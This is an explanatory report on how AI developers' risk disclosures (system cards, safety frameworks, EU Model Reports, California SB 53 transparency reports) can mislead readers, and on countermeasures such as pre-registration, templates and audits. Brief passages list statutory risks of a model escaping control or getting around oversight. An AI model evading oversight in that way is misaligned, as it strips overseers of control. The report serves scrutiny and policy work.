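# Disclosure design features that limit misleading reassurance from AI risk documents

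## What are AI risk documents, and how can they reassure readers wrongly?

An AI risk document is any document in which a developer describes the dangers of its AI models and how it manages them. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish them regularly, often alongside a new model. California and the European Union have written rules about what goes into them. Regulators, customers, insurers and journalists rely on these documents because few outsiders can test a model before its release or look inside the company that built it.

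An AI risk document gives misleading reassurance when it leaves readers more confident in a model's safety than the evidence supports, which can happen even if every line is accurate. Lawmakers and researchers have adopted or proposed several features to prevent this: evaluation criteria fixed in advance, standard reporting templates, mandatory statements of limitations, independent sign-off, whistleblower channels, and penalties for false statements. When California's Legislature passed *California SB 53* (2025), its transparency law for the most capable ("frontier") models, it stated that it wanted more transparency but that safety would still depend in part on developers taking due care.

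### The documents and their readers

Developers write all of the documents below, though outside testers sometimes contribute results.

- A frontier AI framework sets out a developer's standing rules for assessing and reducing severe risks across its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists others from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under *California § 22757.12* (2025), a section of SB 53, a large frontier developer has to publish its framework and comply with it. The EU's name for the same thing is a Safety and Security Framework; METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a hypothetical developer might write.
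- A system card, or model card, is a public report on one model's tests and safeguards. Customers read it when deciding whether to use the model, and researchers read it to check the developer's reasoning.
- A transparency report is the public document that SB 53 requires when a developer releases a frontier model. Its contents, in the summary of Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, include capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results and third-party evaluations. A system card can serve as one.
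- A Model Report (in full, a Safety and Security Model Report) goes to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, before the model reaches the market. Developers that have signed the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) send one. The public may get only a high-level summary, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).
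- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. A developer might argue that the model cannot do the harmful thing at all, or that its safeguards reliably stop it. Company leaders or a regulator can then accept or reject the argument.

The most immediate decision is whether to release a model. Signatories of the EU Code decide whether to proceed based on whether they judge the risks acceptable, and the documents record that judgment. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't be undone because nobody can recall the copies. Outsiders make decisions too. An insurer prices a policy, a hospital signs a contract, or a legislature decides that a new law can wait.

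### How a test becomes a safety claim

Much of the evidence in these documents comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as coaching a novice through making a pathogen. Testers can't run the real thing, so they use stand-ins. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure in four steps:

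1. The evaluators work out how the model could cause harm.
2. They design proxy tasks that should track the dangerous ability.
3. They try to get the model to do those tasks.
4. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for instance by holding back the release.

If the model fails the proxy task, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. The inference holds only if any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task. If there's another route to the harm, failing the proxy task shows little.

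The third step depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The EU Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match it to what a likely misuser could manage (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Better elicitation can raise scores sharply. Luca Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) describes how a Google security team combined GPT-4 Turbo with specialized debugging tools months after the model's release. Its scores on a cyberattack benchmark rose from roughly 5–25 percent to 75–100 percent, depending on the task, so a tester who had stopped at the lower scores could have reported them honestly and still understated what the model could do.

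A threshold is the result at which a developer says it will treat a model as more dangerous; the EU Code uses the term "risk tiers". The most useful thresholds "rule in" or "rule out" an ability with high confidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives a made-up example in which science undergraduates score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is much easier than helping with real lab work, so a model that scores below 60 percent almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A higher-scoring model may or may not have that skill and needs further testing.

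A low score is reassuring only if the test is clearly easier than the dangerous task it stands in for and the model clearly fails it. Even then, the reader needs to know why the model failed. It may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring out its full ability, or its safeguards may have made it refuse. McCaslin and colleagues note that published reports don't always make the reason clear.

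### Five ways to mislead with correct numbers

A fictional system card might include this sentence: "The model scored 54 percent on our cyber benchmark, below our 55 percent alarm level, so it poses no serious cyber risk."

Even if the score is correct and 55 percent really is the alarm level, the conclusion after "so" may not follow. The table lists five facts that a developer could leave out of that sentence. Each illustrates a different failure and is paired with the feature that should counter it.

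| Failure | What the reader of the sentence might not know | Feature that should counter it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses its criteria after seeing the results | The alarm level was 50 percent until the score came in | Criteria fixed in advance (pre-registration) |
| The developer leaves out methods or bad results | The model refused 20 of 100 tasks and the testers marked each refusal as a failure; on the other 80 it scored 67.5 percent | Standard reporting templates |
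| The developer states a conclusion without its limits | On 100 tasks, chance alone could shift the score by about ten points either way | Mandatory statements of limitations |
| The developer asks for trust in claims that nobody outside has checked | The company wrote, ran and graded the benchmark, and has shown it to nobody | Independent sign-off |
| The developer stays silent about what insiders know | Two of the testers had asked in writing for another month of work | Whistleblower channels |

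The ten points are ordinary sampling error. A score of 0.54 on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 0.05, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 64 percent. On a test of that size, a score one point below the alarm level is almost no evidence that the true rate is below it.

Penalties for false statements don't fit neatly into any one row. They give the developer a reason to report both numbers truthfully, but they may or may not apply to the inference introduced by "so".

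Real documents show some version of each failure, though there is least evidence for the first. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, observed that companies make their tests more difficult as newer models pass the older ones. In an OpenAI study of biological risk, an expert score of at least 8 out of 10 for a participant's answers counted as a sign of increased concern, and the researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily. This doesn't show bad faith, because the old tests were often so easy that passing them didn't prove danger, and replacing them can be good science. But a reader who sees only the latest test and its threshold can't tell whether the company improved the test or changed it to avoid a worrying result.

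Omission is easier to document. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed the safety reporting of several leading developers. For Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, Google reported dangerous capability results only with safeguards switched on. It wrote that the model refused more often than earlier models but gave no rate. At the time of the review, customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 (train it further) with no restrictions on their data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. It reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors and didn't mention whether safeguards had been on.

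Reporting only the results without safeguards would also leave a gap, as a small experiment by Bowen and colleagues illustrates. They measured how much four models knew about hazardous chemistry and how often each complied with dangerous requests on the subject:

| Model | Accuracy on hazardous chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
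| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the accuracy column would think GPT-4o and o1 were about equally risky, while one who saw only the compliance column would see no difference between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The compliance test had 39 questions, and the researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

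For a conclusion without its limits, the best-known case is probably the system card for OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. OpenAI rated the model's weapons risk "medium". A "high" rating would have blocked release until the company added safeguards. Its reason for stopping at medium was that the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills, but it released the model before its hands-on laboratory study had finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti went through them one by one:

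- On a test of troubleshooting lab procedures, the final model scored 81 percent. The creators of the test had found that experts with internet access scored about 79 percent, a comparison the system card left out.
- On a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, a near-final version scored 69 percent. The card gave no expert score at all.
- On a test of DNA cloning problems, a near-final version scored 39 percent against 60 percent for experts. This was the only clear gap.

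Righetti concluded that these tests could not show whether o1-preview was dangerous, and doubted whether OpenAI could tell either. A limitations statement listing the missing baselines and the unfinished study would have made every reader aware of that doubt.

Even when the testing is good, outsiders may be unable to check a developer's claims. McCaslin and colleagues mention a controlled trial that Anthropic ran itself, for its Claude 4 report, on whether AI helps people acquire and plan bioweapons, and a public multiple-choice benchmark that OpenAI rewrote as open-ended questions for its o3 model. Both may well have produced better evidence than the off-the-shelf alternative, but outsiders can't judge that without the details, some of which are too sensitive to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that readers are right to be skeptical of companies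 "checking their own homework", since public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. They add that developers keep changing their systems, so a conclusion that was accurate at first can become misleading within days or weeks.

Leaving out what insiders know is the hardest failure for outsiders to detect. McCaslin and colleagues cite press accounts of releases in which the relevant staff had only hours or days to interpret results. They want developers to report how long staff had, along with any notable disagreement among the people who judged the risk. A reader of the 54 percent sentence would want to know that two testers asked for another month. An outside reviewer might also miss that request if the company shares only final results.

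### Safety-washing, and why intent is not needed

Companies in other industries have deceived people on purpose. Volkswagen manipulated emissions testing for its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Critics of AI developers use the word "safetywashing" for a milder and more ambiguous kind of conduct. Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. Scholl's example of greenwashing was Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertisements featuring it. *Beware safety-washing*, by Lizka Vaintrob (2023), defines the term as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case.

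Neither version requires anyone to lie. Scholl acknowledged that greenwashing often does some environmental good and that some of the people behind it sincerely care. Later researchers have used "safetywashing" in other ways. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use it to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They found that scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with general capability, so a developer could look safer just by training a bigger model. *Safety Washing* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, uses the term for any systematic overestimation of safety by current evaluation methods, regardless of motive.

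A commenter on Vaintrob's post pointed out that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term "safety-washing" could be used to attack people who favor a different approach. Vaintrob accepted the point, and it seems right. The term fairly applies to a company that displays concern for safety to win trust its conduct doesn't support. Misleading reassurance is broader because it concerns what readers come to believe, and they can become too confident without anyone being at fault. For example, a team under deadline might elicit a model's capabilities poorly, get a low score and report it faithfully. Barnett and Thiergart had this sort of error in mind when they warned that evaluations should not provide "a false sense of security". A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026) went further and argued that even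 honest, cooperative communication about test results can do harm if it leaves people more complacent.

OpenAI writes that it shares what it learns "so that society can make well-informed choices". Anthropic has promised to release key information about evaluations and deployment, except for sensitive details. That exception is partly justified, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a bioweapon, but it also gives a developer an easy way to hold back embarrassing material. Publishing more also exposes a developer to more criticism. Righetti could criticize the o1-preview card in detail only because OpenAI had published so much, and credited the company for it. The model card for DeepSeek-V3, which Bowen and colleagues also reviewed, contained no safety evaluation for critics to check.

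## What must developers disclose under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53?

Both regimes require a standing framework and a report on each new model, but the documents go to different readers. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office their full framework and a detailed Model Report, and publish at most a summary. Under SB 53, developers post their framework and summaries on a public website, and give the state only a few additional materials in confidence.

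### Who has to disclose

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A "large" frontier developer had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

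Only large developers have to publish anything about risk. A smaller developer can lawfully leave risk out of its transparency report, which needs only seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use.

The law also covers only "catastrophic risks", those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The EU Code covers similar risks and adds "harmful manipulation", such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a large population. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison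 by a Washington think tank, found that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. If a California report doesn't mention manipulation, the reader can't assume the developer looked for it and found nothing.

The EU's Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies can show compliance with the Act by signing and following the Code, which brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

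The Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models, so it reaches fewer companies than the list suggests. The experts who led its drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, Euronews (2025) reported. DeepSeek isn't on the list either.

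### The standing framework

Under SB 53 a large developer has to describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing against them
3. applying safeguards based on the test results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
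6. revising the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. spotting and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff actually follow these processes
10. managing risks from its own internal use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The law lists the topics developers must address but lets them set their own standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, says developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently satisfy topic five by writing that it seldom uses outside evaluators. Still, the list prevents developers from skipping awkward topics altogether and lets readers compare answers across frameworks.

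The EU Code of Practice overlaps heavily with SB 53. Signatories must describe and justify their risk tiers and explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable. They must also set out the safeguards each tier would require, the points in development at which they will run lighter tests, and who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) divides that responsibility into overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risk.

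One EU requirement has no counterpart in California's list. For each risk with tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The estimate helps limit misleading reassurance because a finding of "low risk" can go out of date quickly. A reader who sees "below the tier today, probably above it within nine months" is less likely to be reassured than one who sees only "below the tier today."

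The AI Office receives the whole framework, unredacted, within five business days of its internal approval. Californians can read theirs online, minus any redactions.

### The report on each model

When a large developer releases a frontier model, or a substantially modified one, its California transparency report must include the seven basic items and summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices, but doesn't require it.

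An EU Model Report is much more demanding. Among other things, the signatory has to provide:

- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the testers ran, scored and elicited each test
- a comparison of the scores with human baselines, where these apply
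- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full ability brought out
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the time, access and other resources that testers had
- the limitations of each safety measure
- any available reports from independent external evaluators

Several of these items were missing from documents that critics have faulted. A Model Report would fall short of the Code if it left out expert scores, as the o1-preview card did, or gave results only with safeguards on, as Google did for Gemini 1.5.

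The random samples are a good idea, though five is not many. Take the fictional cyber benchmark, on which the model refused 20 of 100 tasks. If the developer draws five of the 100 transcripts at random, the chance that none of them shows a refusal is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.

So the AI Office would see at least one refusal about 68 percent of the time. With 20 transcripts, the chance rises above 99 percent. The AI Office may request more samples, and the signatory must then supply a sufficiently large number, but only if asked. The California report does not have to include any transcripts.

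A signatory should give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can get up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory sends an interim report with its justification for releasing the model and any major changes to the risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to contain the evaluation results, so for up to three weeks after release the AI Office may have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence. The Code also doesn't require the signatory to wait for the AI Office's approval before release.

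After release, the signatory must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's justification. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### What the public gets to see

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the signatory presumably decides first. The summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the signatory may remove material to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information.

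The duty does not apply to a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that the developer can show is no riskier than a suitable reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, if it meets some further conditions. This exemption is defensible because a small, weak model doesn't need a new public report. But CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, criticized the publication rule as a whole for sharply reducing public scrutiny.

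California has the better rule on redactions. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the original for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing and roughly why. Measure 10.2 of the EU Code does not require developers to mark removals, so a reader of an EU summary may not know that anything was removed.

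The California rule, however, covers only redactions, and a developer that writes a short enough summary has nothing to redact. If a developer writes "we tested for biological risk and found it acceptable" in its transparency report, the rule doesn't cover the missing expert baseline, because it was omitted rather than redacted.

Neither regime gives the public much information about internal use of models. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't require a transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. OES must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and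 they are exempt from the state's public records law. The public can therefore read how a company plans to manage risks from internal use, but not the results of its assessments.

The EU ties its Model Report to a model's market release, which leaves a similar gap beforehand. In the report, the developer must still tell the AI Office how it uses the model to build, oversee or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

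Developers must also report critical safety incidents to OES, normally within 15 days. Starting on January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about these incidents.

### One expert reader or many outside ones

The main argument for the EU's approach is that developers have much less reason to withhold the details of a bioweapons test from a regulator with a duty of secrecy than from the public. The AI Office can also ask follow-up questions. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported.

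The weakness is that so much depends on the AI Office. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also worried that AI Office staff faced so many urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following the frontier of AI development. A regulator that is short of time may skim a 200-page report and accept its conclusion, much as a journalist would accept a two-page one. The Code binds only the companies, so the AI Office has no duty under the Code to warn the public about a weak report. Customers who know that a regulator has the full report may trust the public summary more than they should, though this is only a plausible guess.

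Under California's approach, many more people can read the disclosures, and some of them will be hostile. Righetti needed no special access to notice that the o1-preview card lacked a baseline. Academics, rival companies and insurers can examine a transparency report in the same way. But they can criticize only what the developer chose to include. The fictional 54 percent sentence might well pass as a summary of a cyber assessment and its result, and no outsider could detect the refusals from it.

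The EU's requirements therefore seem better at preventing omissions, and California's at allowing outside scrutiny. CSET pointed out that building separate versions of models this large for different jurisdictions is too expensive for developers, so the same model will often have both a Model Report submitted to the EU's AI Office and a public transparency report in California. The AI Office could compare the two to see whether the public report is more reassuring, though neither set of disclosure rules requires this comparison.

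### How the Legislature narrowed SB 53

SB 53 succeeded a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sums up this approach in its title.

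The Legislature then weakened the checking. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers made these changes, among others, to address opponents' concerns:

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Mandatory from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
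| Models below the computing threshold | Some covered | None covered |
| Power to adjust which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Certain kinds of critical safety incident | Harm not necessary | Only if harm results |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | No good-faith exception | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
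| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labor and AI safety groups supported it.

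The first two rows matter most for misleading reassurance. Audits would have given readers some outside check on the published claims, and public assessments of internal use would have covered the period before a model's release, when outsiders know least. The higher revenue limit probably matters less for now, because few small companies can afford to train a model of this size.

The final version of SB 53 changed the definition of a critical safety incident so that the theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't qualify on its own if nobody gets hurt. The developer wouldn't have to report the theft to OES on that ground, so the annual incident report could make the year look safer than it was.

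One argument for accepting weaker requirements is that they are more likely to become law. SB 1047 would have required more but was never enacted, whereas the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. CSIS found that the most demanding frontier AI bills also failed across the states, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

### New York, Illinois and federal preemption

New York and Illinois have since passed laws built on the same model. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026), John Bailey describes all three state laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

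Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. CSIS notes that, as in California, developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators but don't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill required audits, but legislators dropped the requirement after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

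Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports, report critical incidents and register with state regulators. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent third party to audit annually whether they follow their own framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this audit requirement as the first in the United States.

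A federal law could preempt, or override, state AI laws such as SB 53. Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led to legislation being rolled back or narrowed in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas. It didn't stop the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

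On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act," that would roughly extend the state model nationwide. In October, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, responded to a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono argued that a federal law should override state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. CSIS is more favorable to the states and treats their laws as test beds for a federal one.

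In mid-November 2026, federal preemption was still only a prospect. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) discussed what the incoming Congress might pass and noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The effect of a federal law would depend on its details. For example, Congress could keep the published frameworks that all three states require but eliminate the Illinois audit.

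## Does fixing the evaluation criteria in advance stop developers from moving them?

Developers can still move the criteria after fixing them in advance, but outsiders can see the change if someone compares the original plan with the final report. Researchers call this method pre-registration. Before they run a test, they write a dated plan that describes the test, the analysis and what each possible result would mean.

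Medicine adopted preregistration early. A 1997 US law required researchers to register certain clinical trials, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*). Psychologists took up preregistration more widely after a 2015 project repeated a set of published studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites those figures in arguing that people who run behavioral experiments on AI systems should register their plans too.

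The frameworks that California and the EU require partly fix the criteria in advance, because they commit a developer to thresholds in general terms. But a framework can set the threshold for cyberattacks and still leave staff free, after the first scores come in, to choose the tasks, the prompts and the number of attempts.

### A plan for one test

The developer needs to know what the test is for before choosing any numerical criteria. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision that the test will inform. The evaluators then identify the relevant threats, the abilities those threats depend on, and the level at which each ability becomes dangerous.

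In Gekker and colleagues' running example, an official is deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system. The threat is a software developer with no security training who works at a power plant or similar site. The ability in question is moving from one computer to another inside the site's network, and a possible threshold is doing so with a high chance of evading standard security software. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute does much more damage after the scores are known.

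A full plan for the fictional cyber benchmark, with its alarm level of 55 percent, might look like this:

| Entry | What the developer writes | Change that the entry would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives an untrained attacker little help in breaking into a company network | Switching to a narrower claim that the scores happen to support |
| Test items | 1,200 tasks in a locked file, split at random into eight sets of 150 | Dropping tasks that the model solved |
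| Model version | The exact version due for release, without its safeguards | Testing an earlier, weaker version |
| Elicitation budget | Four engineers for 20 working days, with listed tools, prompts and computing time | Giving up early because the score is conveniently low |
| Number of runs | Eight, one on each set of tasks, all reported | Reporting only the lowest run |
| Threshold | An average of 55 percent or more counts as dangerous | Raising the level after a high score |
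| Result that would overturn the conclusion | An outside team with the same tools and budget averages 55 percent or more | Explaining away a bad result |
| Timestamp | The date and time, from a registry that the developer doesn't control | Writing the plan after the test |
| Public log of deviations | Each change, its date, the reason, and whether staff had seen any scores | Changing the plan quietly |

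Several of these entries have precedents. Vaccaro's template has entries for the exact model version, not just a general name such as "GPT-4", the full wording of every prompt, and a rule for handling refusals. The version matters in practice. For example, two of the three tests behind the o1-preview rating used a near-final model. The 20 working days come from the EU Code, where they are the suggested minimum for most risks and test methods. STREAM, the proposed reporting standard, has an item on what would falsify the conclusion.

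The last entry keeps the plan from being too rigid. Suppose the team discovers after three runs that a software bug has been crashing the model's tools. It should fix the bug, repeat all three runs and log the change. A reader who sees the logged change has more reason to trust the result than one who sees a report that mentions no problems and has no plan.

### The best of eight runs

The number of runs may look like a minor detail, but it can decide the result. Suppose the model's true score, the average it would get over endless runs, is 60 percent. That is above the alarm level, so the developer should treat the model as dangerous. The standard error of one run on 150 tasks is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 150) = 0.04, or 4 points. The alarm level is therefore

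(60 − 55) / 4 = 1.25

standard errors below the true score. A normally distributed score lands at least that far below its mean about 10.6 percent of the time, so a single honest run gives the wrong answer about one time in nine.

Now suppose the team does eight independent runs. The chance that none of them falls below 55 percent is (1 − 0.106)⁸ ≈ 0.41, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.41 = 0.59.

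A team that reports only its lowest run will clear this dangerous model more often than not, without publishing a single false number.

If the plan specifies in advance that the average counts, the extra runs instead give the reader a more precise estimate. The average of eight runs has a standard error of 4 / √8, or about 1.4 points, so the alarm level is more than 3.5 standard errors below the true score.

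| Independent runs | Chance that the lowest is below 55 percent | Chance that the average is below 55 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 59% | 0.02% |

These figures assume fresh tasks for each run. If the team reuses the same 150 tasks, any luck in choosing them affects all eight scores. The chance of at least one low score is then between 11 and 59 percent, and averaging the scores helps less.

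However, a team that changes the setup between runs can do better than 59 percent, because a clumsy prompt or a tight time limit lowers the true score. Vaccaro shows how much the setup can change a result, using a test of whether AI models share anchoring, the human bias in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate toward it. The test used nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the irrelevant number, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, for 2,430 combinations in total. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning the models moved away from the number, to above 1, so a researcher could have picked a defensible setup for almost any conclusion.

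Vaccaro offers this as an illustration rather than a finding about anchoring. A developer testing one finished model also has fewer options, since it can't choose among nine. But the same design still leaves 270 combinations per model, and each takes seconds to run and costs pennies.

### The record in medicine and psychology

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

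Registration is a plausible cause of the drop because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome after seeing the data, the later success rate would have been between 48 and 56 percent, close to the old rate. The exact figure depends on how many of those 12 trials were also among the 2 that succeeded on their main outcome.

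Still, this is a before-and-after comparison of a few dozen trials, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, such as a shift away from placebo comparisons, but they do not claim that registration caused the drop.

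Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later analysis of 120 of the largest trials, found that 33 (about 28 percent) favored the treatment on the main outcome. So 8 percent looks unusually low, and the institute's choice of what to test may explain part of the difference.

Registration also does little if nobody checks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the results of every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the original plans. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report their planned outcomes and declare any changes, but 58 of the 67 trials broke it. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

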